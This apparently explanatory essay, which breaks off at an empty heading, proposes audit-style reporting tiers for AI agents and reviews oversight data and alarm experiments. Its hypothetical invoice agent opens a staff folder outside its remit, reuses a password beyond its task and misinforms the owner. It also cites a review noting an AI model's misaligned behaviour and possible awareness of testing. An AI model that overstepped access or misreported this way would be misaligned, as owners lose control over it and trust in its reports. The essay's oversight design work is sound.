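*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes tiers for agents that write software in regulated fields such as banking. A task's tier depends on whether the code affects a function for which regulators require human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether the bank can undo the change without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

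Suppose a bank asks its agent to lower the threshold for approving loans. Regulators care about credit decisions, so a person must approve the agent's approach before it writes any code, and then approve the release. If the bank wants a date filter in its mobile app, the agent can write and test the code alone, but a person must approve the release because customers will use it. A change to an internal testing tool can go out automatically, with monitoring afterwards.

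Code that affects customers only indirectly needs a person's approval if it involves personal data or if the bank cannot reverse the change. Purely internal code does not need approval just because the change is irreversible, although it would under AWS's rule.

Kang wants uncertain cases to go to a stricter tier, which again resembles the auditor's doubt rule. The published algorithm doesn't always do this, because it checks whether code directly affects customers before it checks the confidence of the classification. An uncertain task that directly affects customers goes to the middle tier, while an equally uncertain internal task goes to the strictest one. This also contradicts Kang's claim that raising any risk can never lead to lighter oversight. Reordering the checks would fix the problem, but a bank that relied on the claim would give some customer-facing code too little scrutiny.

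The main result is that these tiers would preserve 84–97% of an agent's coding speed, with a central estimate of 91%. Kang calculated this from assumptions, and has no data from a working system. The central estimate assumes that 70% of tasks are in the automated tier and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in the middle tier at 85%, and 10% are in the strictest tier at 55%:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%

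If a bank had 50% of its tasks in the automated tier and 30% in the strictest, the same speeds would give 82.5%, which is below Kang's range. The calculation also leaves out errors, so it cannot show whether the reviewers would catch them.

| Scheme | Agent goes ahead | Middle tier | Agent stops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk and reversible actions | Agent acts and the operator knows | High-risk or irreversible actions | Guidance, with no test results |
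| Roitman | Minor actions, which it logs | Agent acts unless the person cancels in time | Serious actions | Textbook description |
| Kang | Low-risk internal code, with monitoring | Agent writes and tests, a person approves the release | A person approves both the approach and the release | Calculated effect on speed, no data from use |

### What people do in practice

There is better evidence on how people use agents already on the market. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and some from other companies' products that use its models.

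New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. However, the figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February 2026 averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.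 Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

About 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many errors users missed, so an interruption rate of 9% could be too low or higher than necessary.

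Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users intervened less without getting worse results, although the agent itself probably improved over those months.

Agents also stop on their own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the agent contacts the person only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. It warns that people who are less involved may approve actions less carefully, and that the agent may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential.

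Claude Code seems to have some sense of when to ask. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. These were the most common reasons it stopped:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
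| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Requests for approval make up only about a ninth of the total. None of the five reasons is to tell the user about the agent's own mistake. The remaining 8% might include such reports, or the agent might mention mistakes in its ordinary summaries, which this table doesn't cover.

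Anthropic examined 998,481 agent actions in products built by other companies, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that rate held for one agent, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would prompt a person about eight times per 1,000 actions. Nearly half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, and an agent that mostly sends emails would have a rate well above the average.

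About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made all of these classifications, and staff could not check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules.

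Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic sells an agent and would benefit from that policy, but its data suggest that many users would turn approval prompts off if they could.

### Permission before, errors after

Most of these schemes sort actions in advance by the harm they might do, whereas auditors sort errors they have already found by how much they affect the accounts.

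A permission scheme would put both payments for the coffee supplier's duplicate £640 invoice in the same tier, because each is an ordinary amount going to a known supplier. If that were the notify tier, the owner would get two messages saying that £640 had gone out. The second payment is an error only because the first had already settled the bill, and the agent has to compare the invoices to discover this.

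Some errors involve no action. If the agent forgets to pay the electricity bill, there is nothing to approve. An approved action can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose the owner agrees to change milk supplier because the agent tells her it will save £50 a month, and a week later the agent discovers that it misread the price list. She has already given permission, so the approval rules don't require the agent to tell her about the mistake.

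Companies have permission tiers too. A junior manager might be able to approve a £500 purchase, while a £50,000 purchase needs a director's signature. Auditors check whether people follow these limits, but they don't take a signature as proof that the purchase is recorded in the right year's accounts. The company still needs the limits, because it can't always get the money back after finding an error.

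*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways for people to oversee agents. A person may approve actions beforehand, review the results before the agent continues, or hear from the agent only when it meets a warning sign such as sensitive data or low confidence. Reviewing results is closest to auditing, because the reviewer can see what happened.

AI laboratories also monitor their own agents. A risk report from Anthropic lists informal monitoring by staff as they work, automatic checks on Claude Code use, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. The list groups monitoring by the source of the evidence, whereas an auditor's rules for routing findings also depend on how serious a finding is.

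### Does anyone keep a running total?

AWS's guidance has no equivalent of the schedule of misstatements. AWS advises customers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's name, their reasons and the time, and to watch for a growing queue of requests. The log would show which payments the café owner approved. If the agent paid the dairy's £18 delivery charges without asking, there would be no decision to log, and nobody would add up the charges.

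Kang's scheme comes closer, because it uses a count to decide when a type of task can move to a lighter tier. The type needs at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. A single anomaly moves it straight back up. The count affects how closely people supervise the agent in future, but it doesn't measure how much error has built up in the work they already have.

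Twenty releases is also a small sample. An agent whose releases each independently had a 10% chance of a detectable fault would still have about a 12% chance of producing 20 in a row without one. Faults that the monitoring misses would not end the run.

Zhou and colleagues describe systems that log error rates and use repeated failures to flag a set of the agent's instructions for revision. Developers, investigators and the agent itself can use these records, but their purpose is to debug and audit the system. The review does not describe a total that goes to the principal. The café owner would benefit if her agent made fewer mistakes next month, but she would still not know what this month's mistakes had cost her.

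Outside reviewers sometimes consider small findings together. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some low-severity cases of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and was concerned that the model might have recognised when it was being tested. Together, these gave METR the impression that similar behaviour might remain undetected. Auditors similarly treat a small error as a sign of others, but they can also add up the amounts involved, and METR's cases have no amounts.

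## What would audit-style tiers look like for an AI agent?

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent that pays about 400 invoices a month, worth £60,000 in total. Some businesses already let AI do certain accounts payable work from start to finish with minimal human intervention, according to *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, a post by the research company Forrester. Others keep a person in charge of the money. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* gives the example of an agent that may reconcile invoices and flag discrepancies but can't release funds without escalation.

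In this untested illustration, a firm's agent can release funds. The owner says that losing £2,000 a month would change how she uses the agent, so that amount is the equivalent of overall materiality. A working threshold of £1,200, the equivalent of performance materiality, determines how closely her bookkeeper checks the agent's payments. Amounts below £40 count as trivial.

One month goes like this:

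| Day | What happens | Amount | Errors so far | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent pays late and the supplier charges a fee | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| 6 | The agent opens a folder of staff records, outside its remit | None | £90 | £90 |
| 10 | The agent pays an invoice twice | £600 | £690 | £690 |
| 13 | Another late fee | £150 | £840 | £840 |
| 17 | The supplier returns the duplicate payment | | £840 | £240 |
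| 20 | A rounding fault comes to light, which has overpaid 300 invoices by 50p each | £150 | £990 | £390 |
| 24 | A third late fee | £260 | £1,250 | £650 |
| 27 | The agent renews a software contract that nobody uses and the firm cannot cancel | £480 | £1,730 | £1,130 |

### Three rules for the same month

If the agent reports only single events of £1,000 or more, the owner hears nothing all month. The largest event was £600.

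With the line at £50, the agent interrupts her five times, about the three late fees, the duplicate payment and the renewal. She hears about the renewal after it has gone through, too late to do anything about it. She doesn't hear about the folder, which cost nothing, or the rounding fault, whose errors were only 50p each. If she lowered the line to 50p, the agent would report the fault but send her 305 messages, none of them about the folder.

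With tiers, the agent reports the folder at once because of its nature and asks her before it renews the contract. It puts everything else into a weekly digest with running totals. When the month's errors reach £1,600, the agent prompts a review.

If the owner refuses the renewal, the error total stays at £1,250 and there is no review. But suppose she approves it because the agent wrongly tells her that two people still use the software. The £480 then counts as an error despite her approval, and the total rises to £1,730 once someone discovers the mistake.

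| Rule | Interruptions | Errors the owner hears about | What she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at £1,000 an event | 0 | None | Everything |
| One line at £50 an event | 5 | £1,580 | The rounding fault and the folder |
| Tiers | 3, for the folder, the renewal and the review | £1,730 and the folder | Nothing this month |

The example month is designed so that the three rules give different results. If the only error had been a £3,000 payment to the wrong supplier, the agent would have interrupted her once under each rule.

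### From audit thresholds to agent rules

| In an audit | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Overall materiality | £2,000 a month. The agent interrupts the owner about any single error this large, and prompts a review when the month's errors reach £1,600 |
| Performance materiality | £1,200. The bookkeeper uses it to decide how many payments to check. It triggers no message |
| Clearly trivial threshold | £40 for all the errors with one cause. The agent leaves smaller items out of the digest |
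| Schedule of misstatements | The digest, which lists each error, its cause, its cost and whether the firm got the money back |
| Override by nature | The agent reports certain matters at once, whatever they cost |

Auditing has no counterpart to asking before the renewal, because auditors mostly examine what has already happened. That step comes from permission schemes such as the one AWS recommends, which would make the agent ask before every irreversible action. In this design, the agent asks only about contracts that cost more than £40 and that the firm can't cancel.

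AWS also wants a safe default in case nobody answers. Many contracts renew automatically, so doing nothing would commit the firm to another year. The agent therefore has to ask well before the notice period ends. If the owner still hasn't replied, giving notice is probably safer, since the firm can usually sign up again, but giving notice would be a bad default for the firm's insurance.

The working threshold affects the checking through a calculation. Suppose the bookkeeper picks pounds at random from the £60,000 and examines the invoice that each one helped to pay. If payments that should never have gone out total £1,200, each pick has a 2% chance of landing on one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the bookkeeper needs enough picks, *n*, that

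1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest *n* that works is 149. With a threshold of £2,000, it would be 89. The extra 60 picks make the bookkeeper likely to find a problem before it costs £2,000.

The £40 line applies to each cause because the rounding errors would otherwise never reach the digest. European law has a precedent for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out which cybersecurity incidents cloud providers, online marketplaces and similar companies must report. One test is a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Smaller incidents count as a single significant one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the financial test.

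To group errors by cause, the agent has to keep a record of the small ones. Auditors don't normally add up the errors they discard, but software can do so with almost no extra work. The £40 line therefore only affects what the owner reads. The digest could end with "23 other errors, £31 in total", much as the FRC lets auditors give a committee the number and total of many small errors. Without that total, 50 unrelated errors of £39 each could cost her £1,950 without her knowing.

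### What the review is for

Auditing standards require a rethink when the total approaches materiality, but they don't say how close it has to be. The £1,600 is 80% of the owner's limit. *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, a guide from the data company Snowflake to controlling its agents' running costs, also uses a notification threshold of 80 in its example, apparently meaning 80% of the budget.

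In the review, the owner and the bookkeeper look for anything that could push the total over the limit. The three late fees are the obvious place to start, because they total £500 and each is larger than the last. If the agent has misread one supplier's 14-day terms as 30 days, correcting a single setting may end the fees. If it misreads every supplier's terms, more fees are already coming.

They could also cut the working threshold from £1,200 to £800, which would raise the number of picks from 149 to 224. With only 400 invoices a month, it might then be simpler to check them all.

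An automatic stop at £2,000 would be cruder. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes one for AI running costs. Once cumulative spending reaches a limit, it blocks further requests until the time window resets. Blocking the invoice agent would leave bills unpaid and cause more late fees. The owner could instead approve each payment herself for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models this choice as a switch between full delegation, which costs less to run, and joint decisions with a person, which help contain errors that trigger further errors. In the model, the right amount of human involvement changes as incidents accumulate.

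### Who sets the amounts?

The owner sets the £2,000 because she bears the losses. She may not know the right figure at first, but after a few digests she will have a better idea of what bothers her, and she should revise the figure if the firm grows or shrinks. The bookkeeper sets the £1,200 based on how often the agent makes mistakes. That figure should probably start lower for a new agent, as some audit firms advise for a new client.

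Neither the agent nor the company that sells it should set these thresholds, since higher ones would make both look better. Large companies can require two signatures, as in the "materiality scoring" system that *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes, where the head of a business line rates the harm an agent could do from 1 to 10 and the chief risk officer countersigns. A small firm could ask its outside accountant to do this. Because the score measures possible harm, it could help the owner choose thresholds, but it would not count errors the agent has already made.

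People already set similar limits on payments. Under Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments*, a British standard, a customer who allows automatic transfers between their own accounts must agree a maximum for each payment and another for each set period, such as a day, week or month. For commercial payments of this kind, *Creating a cVRP Consent*, documentation from the payment company Modulr, requires at least one cumulative limit. But these limits cap spending whether or not it is a mistake, so the duplicate £600 could fit within both kinds of limit.

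The owner also needs to be sure the agent can't change the thresholds. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a payment system in which a separate service must sign each payment, so the agent doesn't enforce its own spending limits. The reporting rules could run outside the agent in the same way.

### When someone else runs the agent

Suppose the firm hires a bookkeeping company, the operator, to set up and supervise the agent. The operator is then like management in an audit, and the owner is like the audit committee.

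The operator should hear promptly about every error above the trivial line, because it can fix the rounding fault and ask the supplier for the £600. The owner can wait for the digest, but it should include errors the operator has corrected. The £600 error cost the owner nothing in the end, but it shows how reliable the service is, and the operator has an incentive to keep quiet about it. American audit committees hear about many corrected errors for the same reasons.

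The operator might decide not to fix the rounding fault because it costs only £150 a month. If so, the operator should have to give its reasons in the digest. The FRC suggests that asking board members for written reasons for leaving errors uncorrected may help focus their attention on those errors.

The agent should report the folder directly to the owner, because the operator may have caused the problem by giving the agent too much access. The agent should also tell the operator, so that the operator can remove the access. But the operator's copy should not repeat anything from the folder, since the operator's staff may have no right to see the firm's personnel records.

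### When do the totals reset?

The owner's limit is monthly, but a total that resets on the first of each month could miss large losses that span two months. If the agent lost £1,900 in the last week of March and another £1,900 in the first week of April, neither month's total would reach £2,000, but a rolling 30-day total would reach £3,800. The Open Banking standard has the same weakness, because its periods start on the date of consent or follow the calendar. A payment company could use up one period's limit just before the reset and the next period's just after it.

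A persistent fault needs a record that covers more than one month. At £150 a month, the rounding fault would never bring a monthly total near £2,000, but it would cost £1,800 in a year. The SEC staff gave a similar example, in which a $20 annual error grew to $100, and their answer was to measure both the new error and the accumulated one. The digest can do this by showing what each unresolved fault has cost this month and since it began. Each entry should stay in the digest until someone fixes the fault and decides what to do about the money.

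A review should not reset the totals either. If it did, an agent that had lost £1,700 in three weeks would be allowed to lose another £2,000 in the fourth.

### Errors the firm recovers from

The owner asked about losses, so the agent should compare her £2,000 limit with the £1,130 that the firm has not recovered. It uses the full £1,730 to decide when to prompt a review. The FRC's wording supports a similar distinction. Auditors reconsider their plan when the errors they have *accumulated* approach materiality, and they judge the finished accounts on the errors that remain *uncorrected*.

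Counting only losses would hide a badly run process. An agent that each week paid one £600 invoice twice and always recovered the extra payment would show no losses after four weeks, but £2,400 of errors. The owner would want to know before a supplier refused to refund her.

Recovering money also costs money. When companies calculate their losses under the European Commission's rules, they include staff costs and fees for breaching contracts. If the bookkeeper spent two hours at £20 an hour getting the £600 back, that time cost the firm £40, which the £1,130 leaves out.

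Refunds should count against the error they correct. Suppose a supplier returns £600 in April for a duplicate payment in March. If the agent subtracted the refund from April's losses, it could lose £2,600 in April before the net total reached £2,000.

Savings should not cancel errors either. If the agent negotiates a £300 discount with one supplier, the late fees still cost £500 and their cause still needs fixing.

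### Several agents with one limit

Suppose the firm adds an agent that orders supplies and another that pays staff expenses. The limit is still £2,000, because the owner cares about the firm's total loss. If each agent kept its own total, the three could lose £900 each without prompting a review, and the firm would be £2,700 worse off. The agents therefore need to record their errors in a single list.

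Audits of groups of companies offer a model for this. In its edition of ISA 600, the FRC requires the auditor of each subsidiary to report errors above a set amount to the group's auditor, and that amount cannot exceed what is clearly trivial for the whole group. Each agent's threshold for reporting to the shared list would therefore be £40 or lower. The subsidiary's auditor must also report corrected errors, so the recovered £600 would go on the list too.

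Each agent's working threshold must be lower than the firm's £1,200. Three agents of similar size, treated the same way as the subsidiaries earlier, could each have a threshold of about £690 if their errors were independent, £490 if the correlation were 0.5, and £400 if they always went wrong together.

Agents built on the same AI model probably belong towards the bottom of that range. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, notes that when agents replace people, the agents' actions are often more correlated because their training is similar. The FRC lets auditors treat several companies as one if they share managers and systems. The bookkeeper could likewise treat agents as one if they share a model and instructions.

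*CENTRY* (2026) proposes dividing risk differently, with a "risk budget" that limits the expected harm from each component of an AI system. If each of the three agents loses £500 in an average month, the firm loses £1,500 on average, however closely their errors are linked. But the owner wants to avoid months in which she loses over £2,000, and the chance of such a month depends on how the errors are linked. A budget based on averages would still need a margin for this.

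Errors can also pass between agents. If the ordering agent buys the same printer twice, the invoice agent may correctly pay two valid invoices. The shared list should show one loss, so the agents need to record which order each payment belongs to. Otherwise the loss might appear twice or not at all. According to *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, it is an open question whether incidents fade or grow as they spread between agents.

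A chain of agents can lose money even when none of them makes a mistake, in which case a shared list of errors would stay empty. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a scenario at a technology company where one agent closes sales, another records the revenue, a third buys services from outside suppliers and a fourth updates commissions. Every action is within the agent's authority, but in 87 cases the company pays more in commission than it earns on the deal, and nobody notices for nine months.

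The two authors work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls, and their scenario doesn't show how often this happens. But their remedy seems sensible. They want companies to trace each transaction across all the systems it passes through, so someone can check whether it made money overall. At the small firm, the bookkeeper could follow a few purchases each month from order to final payment.

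### Harms without a price

The folder adds nothing to the running total, however serious it turns out to be. The owner should still judge such items together even though she can't add them up, as the FRC requires of auditors in ISA 450.

The agent could help by keeping a second list with no total. Each entry would show what happened, who was affected, which permission or instruction it concerned, and whether anything similar had happened before. Suppose over the next month the agent sends one employee's expense claim to a supplier, then reuses a password the owner gave it for a single task. Together with the folder entry, these suggest that the agent has access to too much and doesn't respect the limits on how it may use it, even though they might look unrelated. The owner can see this by reading the three entries together, but not from a count of them.

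Some designers prefer a single score. *AURA* (2025) rates each of an agent's actions on several dimensions of risk and combines the ratings into one normalised figure, while keeping the breakdown. This could help the owner decide which of a hundred actions to look at first. It works less well as a running total. If actions were scored from 0 to 9 on money, privacy and safety, with equal weights, a severe privacy breach that scored 0, 9 and 0 would average 3 and add as much to the total as an action that scored 3 on everything. The owner would want to hear about the breach immediately, but might not care about the other action.

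Putting a price on the breach doesn't help much either. If the owner valued each privacy breach at £100, two of them would count for less than the largest late fee, even though the employees affected might consider them more serious. Any direct costs, such as £200 for legal advice, belong in the money total, but the breach itself should stay on the other list.

The European Commission also judges these harms separately from financial loss. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause a death, considerable damage to someone's health or the theft of trade secrets. Suspected malicious access also counts if it could severely disrupt the company's operations. But the rule that combines recurring incidents applies only if their total financial loss is large enough. A company could leak a few customers' details every month through the same fault and never meet that test. The FRC's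 approach is better for recurring incidents because it doesn't depend on a financial total.

When safety is at stake, the agent should report what could have happened as well as what did. Suppose it fails to pay a £90 bill and the contractor cancels the firm's fire alarm inspection. The missed payment may cost the firm nothing, but people are working in a building whose alarm nobody has tested. The agent should report this at once, even if the contractor agrees to come back.

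The owner also needs to know when the agent exceeds its authority, because her other rules depend on the agent staying within its limits. If it can open a folder she thought was closed to it, she should check whether it can also pay suppliers she has not approved.

Reporting something at once doesn't mean it is serious, and the folder might contain only old lunch orders. The owner could then tell the agent to put similar cases in the digest. She should make that decision herself, and the agent should be free only to move matters to a more urgent tier on its own.

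Other harms may never appear on either list because no single event is worth reporting. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that people who look for identifiable incidents may overlook harms that build up through everyday use. It presents these harms as possibilities to investigate, not proven effects. In the small firm, the agent might get permission to open one more folder each month, always for a good reason, until it can read almost everything. The owner would notice only if, perhaps twice a year, she looked through a full list of what it can open.

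## When do several tiers beat a single line?

A digest takes time to read, and the principal may read it too late to prevent a loss. It is worth having only if it leaves the principal better off than either an interruption or silence would, counting both the harm prevented and the time spent.

### Three ways to handle one matter

Let *s* be the harm, in pounds, to expect if the principal never hears about a matter. Suppose a digest entry costs £2 of her time to read and prevents 60% of that harm. An interruption costs £30, mostly because it breaks into her other work, but it prevents 95%. These figures are invented, and the three options cost her:

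- silence: *s*
- a digest entry: £2 + 0.4*s*
- an interruption: £30 + 0.05*s*

The agent should choose the cheapest of silence, the digest and an interruption. The digest is cheaper than silence when *s* is above £3.33, because 60% of *s* is then more than the £2 the digest costs. An interruption is cheaper than the digest when *s* is above £80, because the extra 35% of *s* it prevents is then more than the extra £28 it costs. An agent with a single line has no digest, so it should interrupt from £31.58, where 95% of *s* equals the £30 cost of an interruption.

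| Expected harm | Silence | Digest | Interruption | Best with a single line | Best with tiers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £2 | £2.80 | £30.10 | £2 | £2 | none |
| £20 | £20 | £10 | £31 | £20 | £10 | £10 |
| £50 | £50 | £22 | £32.50 | £32.50 | £22 | £10.50 |
| £200 | £200 | £82 | £40 | £40 | £40 | none |

At £20, the principal learns from the digest about something she would otherwise never have heard of, and at £50 the digest spares her an interruption. The largest saving is £16.95, at £31.58, which is exactly where the single line sits.

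The total saving depends on how many matters fall between £3.33 and £80. For an agent with 20 matters a month at £20 each and ten at £50 each, the digest would save the principal £305 a month. If the agent's mistakes cost either pennies or thousands, the digest would save nothing.

This kind of calculation predates AI agents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces it to Horvitz's research on when software should take the initiative, which weighed acting alone against the burden of interrupting, the value of asking and the option of waiting. Related work on notifications also considered how long a message could wait and what the person was paying attention to.

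The £30 cost of an interruption varies with what the principal is doing. If she is between jobs and an interruption costs only £5, the digest is the best choice only from £3.33 to £8.57. If an interruption costs £3, the digest is never the best choice, and the agent may as well tell her directly.

### When the middle tier is useless

Suppose a digest entry costs *d* and prevents a share *p* of the harm, while an interruption costs *c* and prevents a larger share *q*. The digest becomes better than silence at *d*/*p*, and an interruption becomes better than silence at *c*/*q*. If the second point comes first, the agent should go straight from silence to interrupting. The middle tier is therefore worth using only if

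*p* > *d* × *q* ÷ *c*

With the figures above, this is 2 × 0.95 ÷ 30, or about 6.3%.

| Share of harm the digest prevents | Digest is the best choice | Largest saving on one matter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | from £3.33 to £80 | £16.95 |
| 30% | from £6.67 to £43.08 | £7.47 |
| 10% | from £20 to £32.94 | £1.16 |
| 5% | never | none |

A digest could easily fall below 6.3% if nobody reads it, and it could also do so if the agent has done something that nobody can undo. For example, if the agent emails the payroll to a stranger on Monday, the principal can't retrieve it after reading the digest on Friday.

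The test applies to each kind of matter separately. A digest might prevent 90% of the harm from a recurring late fee, because the principal can stop the next one, but none of the harm from the leaked payroll. The average would be well above 6.3%, but the leak still wouldn't belong in the digest.

People who open the digest may still miss important errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed display of the agent's steps, with summaries between them, missed small errors that had large effects. A digest that reads like a log could have the same problem.

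Interruptions can lose their value too. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies with findings on alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Many false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, and some staff turned them off.

If the principal got so many interruptions that each prevented only 50% of the harm, interruptions would be less effective than the digest and cost 15 times as much. A middle tier can help avoid this by reducing the number of interruptions, a benefit the simple model doesn't include. But every extra entry makes the digest longer, so *p* can fall for the same reason.

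### Experiments with graded alarms

The closest tested case is the alarm in a control room or cockpit. An on-off alarm has one threshold, while a graded or "likelihood" alarm has several and uses colour or wording to show how likely a real problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. Their experiment used four grades and found a benefit only when people were busy, but it had just four participants.

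*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) describes a larger test with 60 people and a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. They could "repair" a container if they thought it was faulty. They lost the same number of points for repairing a good container as for ignoring a faulty one.

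Half of the participants had an on-off alarm, which went off for 68 of every 100 containers and was right 43% of those times. The others had an alarm with three grades. It showed green for "all clear" and split the same 68 alerts into 16 red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and 52 amber warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

Among participants who could not check an alert before responding, those with the on-off alarm responded to about 70% of alerts. Those with the graded alarm responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber alerts, and made fewer wrong decisions overall.

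Other participants could check data on the container first. Accuracy improved with both alarms, and the difference between them disappeared. The graded alarm still saved effort, because people using it checked only 37% of the red alarms, while those using the on-off alarm checked 92% of all alerts. Whether or not they could check the data, people with the graded alarm completed more orders and said they trusted the system more.

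The response rates suggest that the grades improved accuracy by reducing unnecessary repairs, not by catching more faults. If participants who couldn't check responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same colour, the on-off group would have repaired about 27 good containers per 100 and overlooked about 10 faulty ones. The graded group would have repaired about 13 good ones and overlooked about 11 faulty ones.

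*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports a matching result from a second experiment with the same plant. The 44 participating students used an on-off alarm or one with three or four grades. Three grades led to fewer wrong decisions than the on-off alarm, and four led to fewer still. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults did not change significantly. Neither graded system helped people complete more orders.

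The students with four grades responded to all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow warnings. They may have been treating the four grades as two, with yellow meaning "fine" and amber meaning "repair". If so, an on-off alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber might have done as well.

### A better single line

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this with 60 students in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* They added a stricter on-off alarm, which went off only where the four-grade system would have shown amber or red. This alarm was right 69% of the time.

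The stricter on-off alarm did best. By design it stayed silent for more faulty containers than any other system in the experiment, but its users missed the fewest faulty containers because they responded to the alarms they got. They also distinguished good containers from faulty ones better than any other group. The four-grade alarm beat the original on-off alarm on that measure, but the three-grade alarm did not reliably do so. Ten of the 14 people using the four-grade alarm ignored nearly all its yellow warnings.

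| Experiment | Participants | Systems compared | Accuracy | Response to alerts | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 60 | On-off, three grades | Fewer wrong decisions with grades, but only if people could not check | 99% of red and 31% of amber, against about 70% with on-off | Better with grades |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 44 | On-off, three grades, four grades | Fewer unnecessary repairs with grades, no fewer missed faults | Nearly all yellow warnings ignored | No difference |
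| Zirk and colleagues | 60 | Two on-off alarms, three grades, four grades | Best with the stricter on-off alarm | Every alarm answered with the stricter on-off alarm | No difference |

The scoring explains much of this. It penalized both kinds of mistake equally, so a participant should have repaired a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Someone with three grades should therefore have responded to red and ignored amber. With the proportions in these experiments, that would have meant 2 unnecessary repairs and 16 missed faults per 100 containers, or 18 mistakes. Responding to every alarm from the stricter on-off system would have meant about 11 unnecessary repairs and 7 missed faults, also 18 in total.

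So even a perfect user would have made no fewer mistakes in total with the extra grade. The graded systems looked good in the earlier experiments partly because the on-off alarm used for comparison went off too often.

Zirk and colleagues still saw a use for four grades. They doubted that designers in most fields would accept an alarm designed to stay silent about some real faults, since the designers might be held liable for the faults it missed. Four grades let a designer report every suspected fault while most users act only on the stronger warnings.

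### Other results are mixed

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people who know how likely an alarm is to be true may respond less often, but a larger share of their responses are to true alarms. As in the 1988 experiment, the benefit was clearest under a high workload.

Colcombe's dissertation reports less encouraging results from four experiments in which people watched a cockpit display of nearby aircraft while doing a tracking or memory task. A lower alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, made them worse at the other task. Using three alert grades instead of two did not prevent this.

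Grades can also fail when people have their own evidence to combine with the machine's. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on decision aids, found that people did about as well with on-off cues as with more informative graded ones. They did better with the aid than without it, but far worse than if they had combined its advice efficiently with their own judgement. In three further experiments the aid gave its advice as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, by Bartlett and McCarley, likewise found that changing the format did not change how much people relied on the aid.

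Evidence from real work comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about drugs that may interact dangerously. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues, using 2004 data. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the software graded them, and only 34% where it did not. This was not a randomised trial, and 100% is suspiciously high. Doctors may have taken the top grade seriously, or the software may have given them little choice.

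A severe label doesn't guarantee attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and doctors had overridden 88.2% of them. They were probably right most of the time, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts. With so many false alarms in the top grade, doctors could no longer learn much from it.

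### From alarms to agent reports

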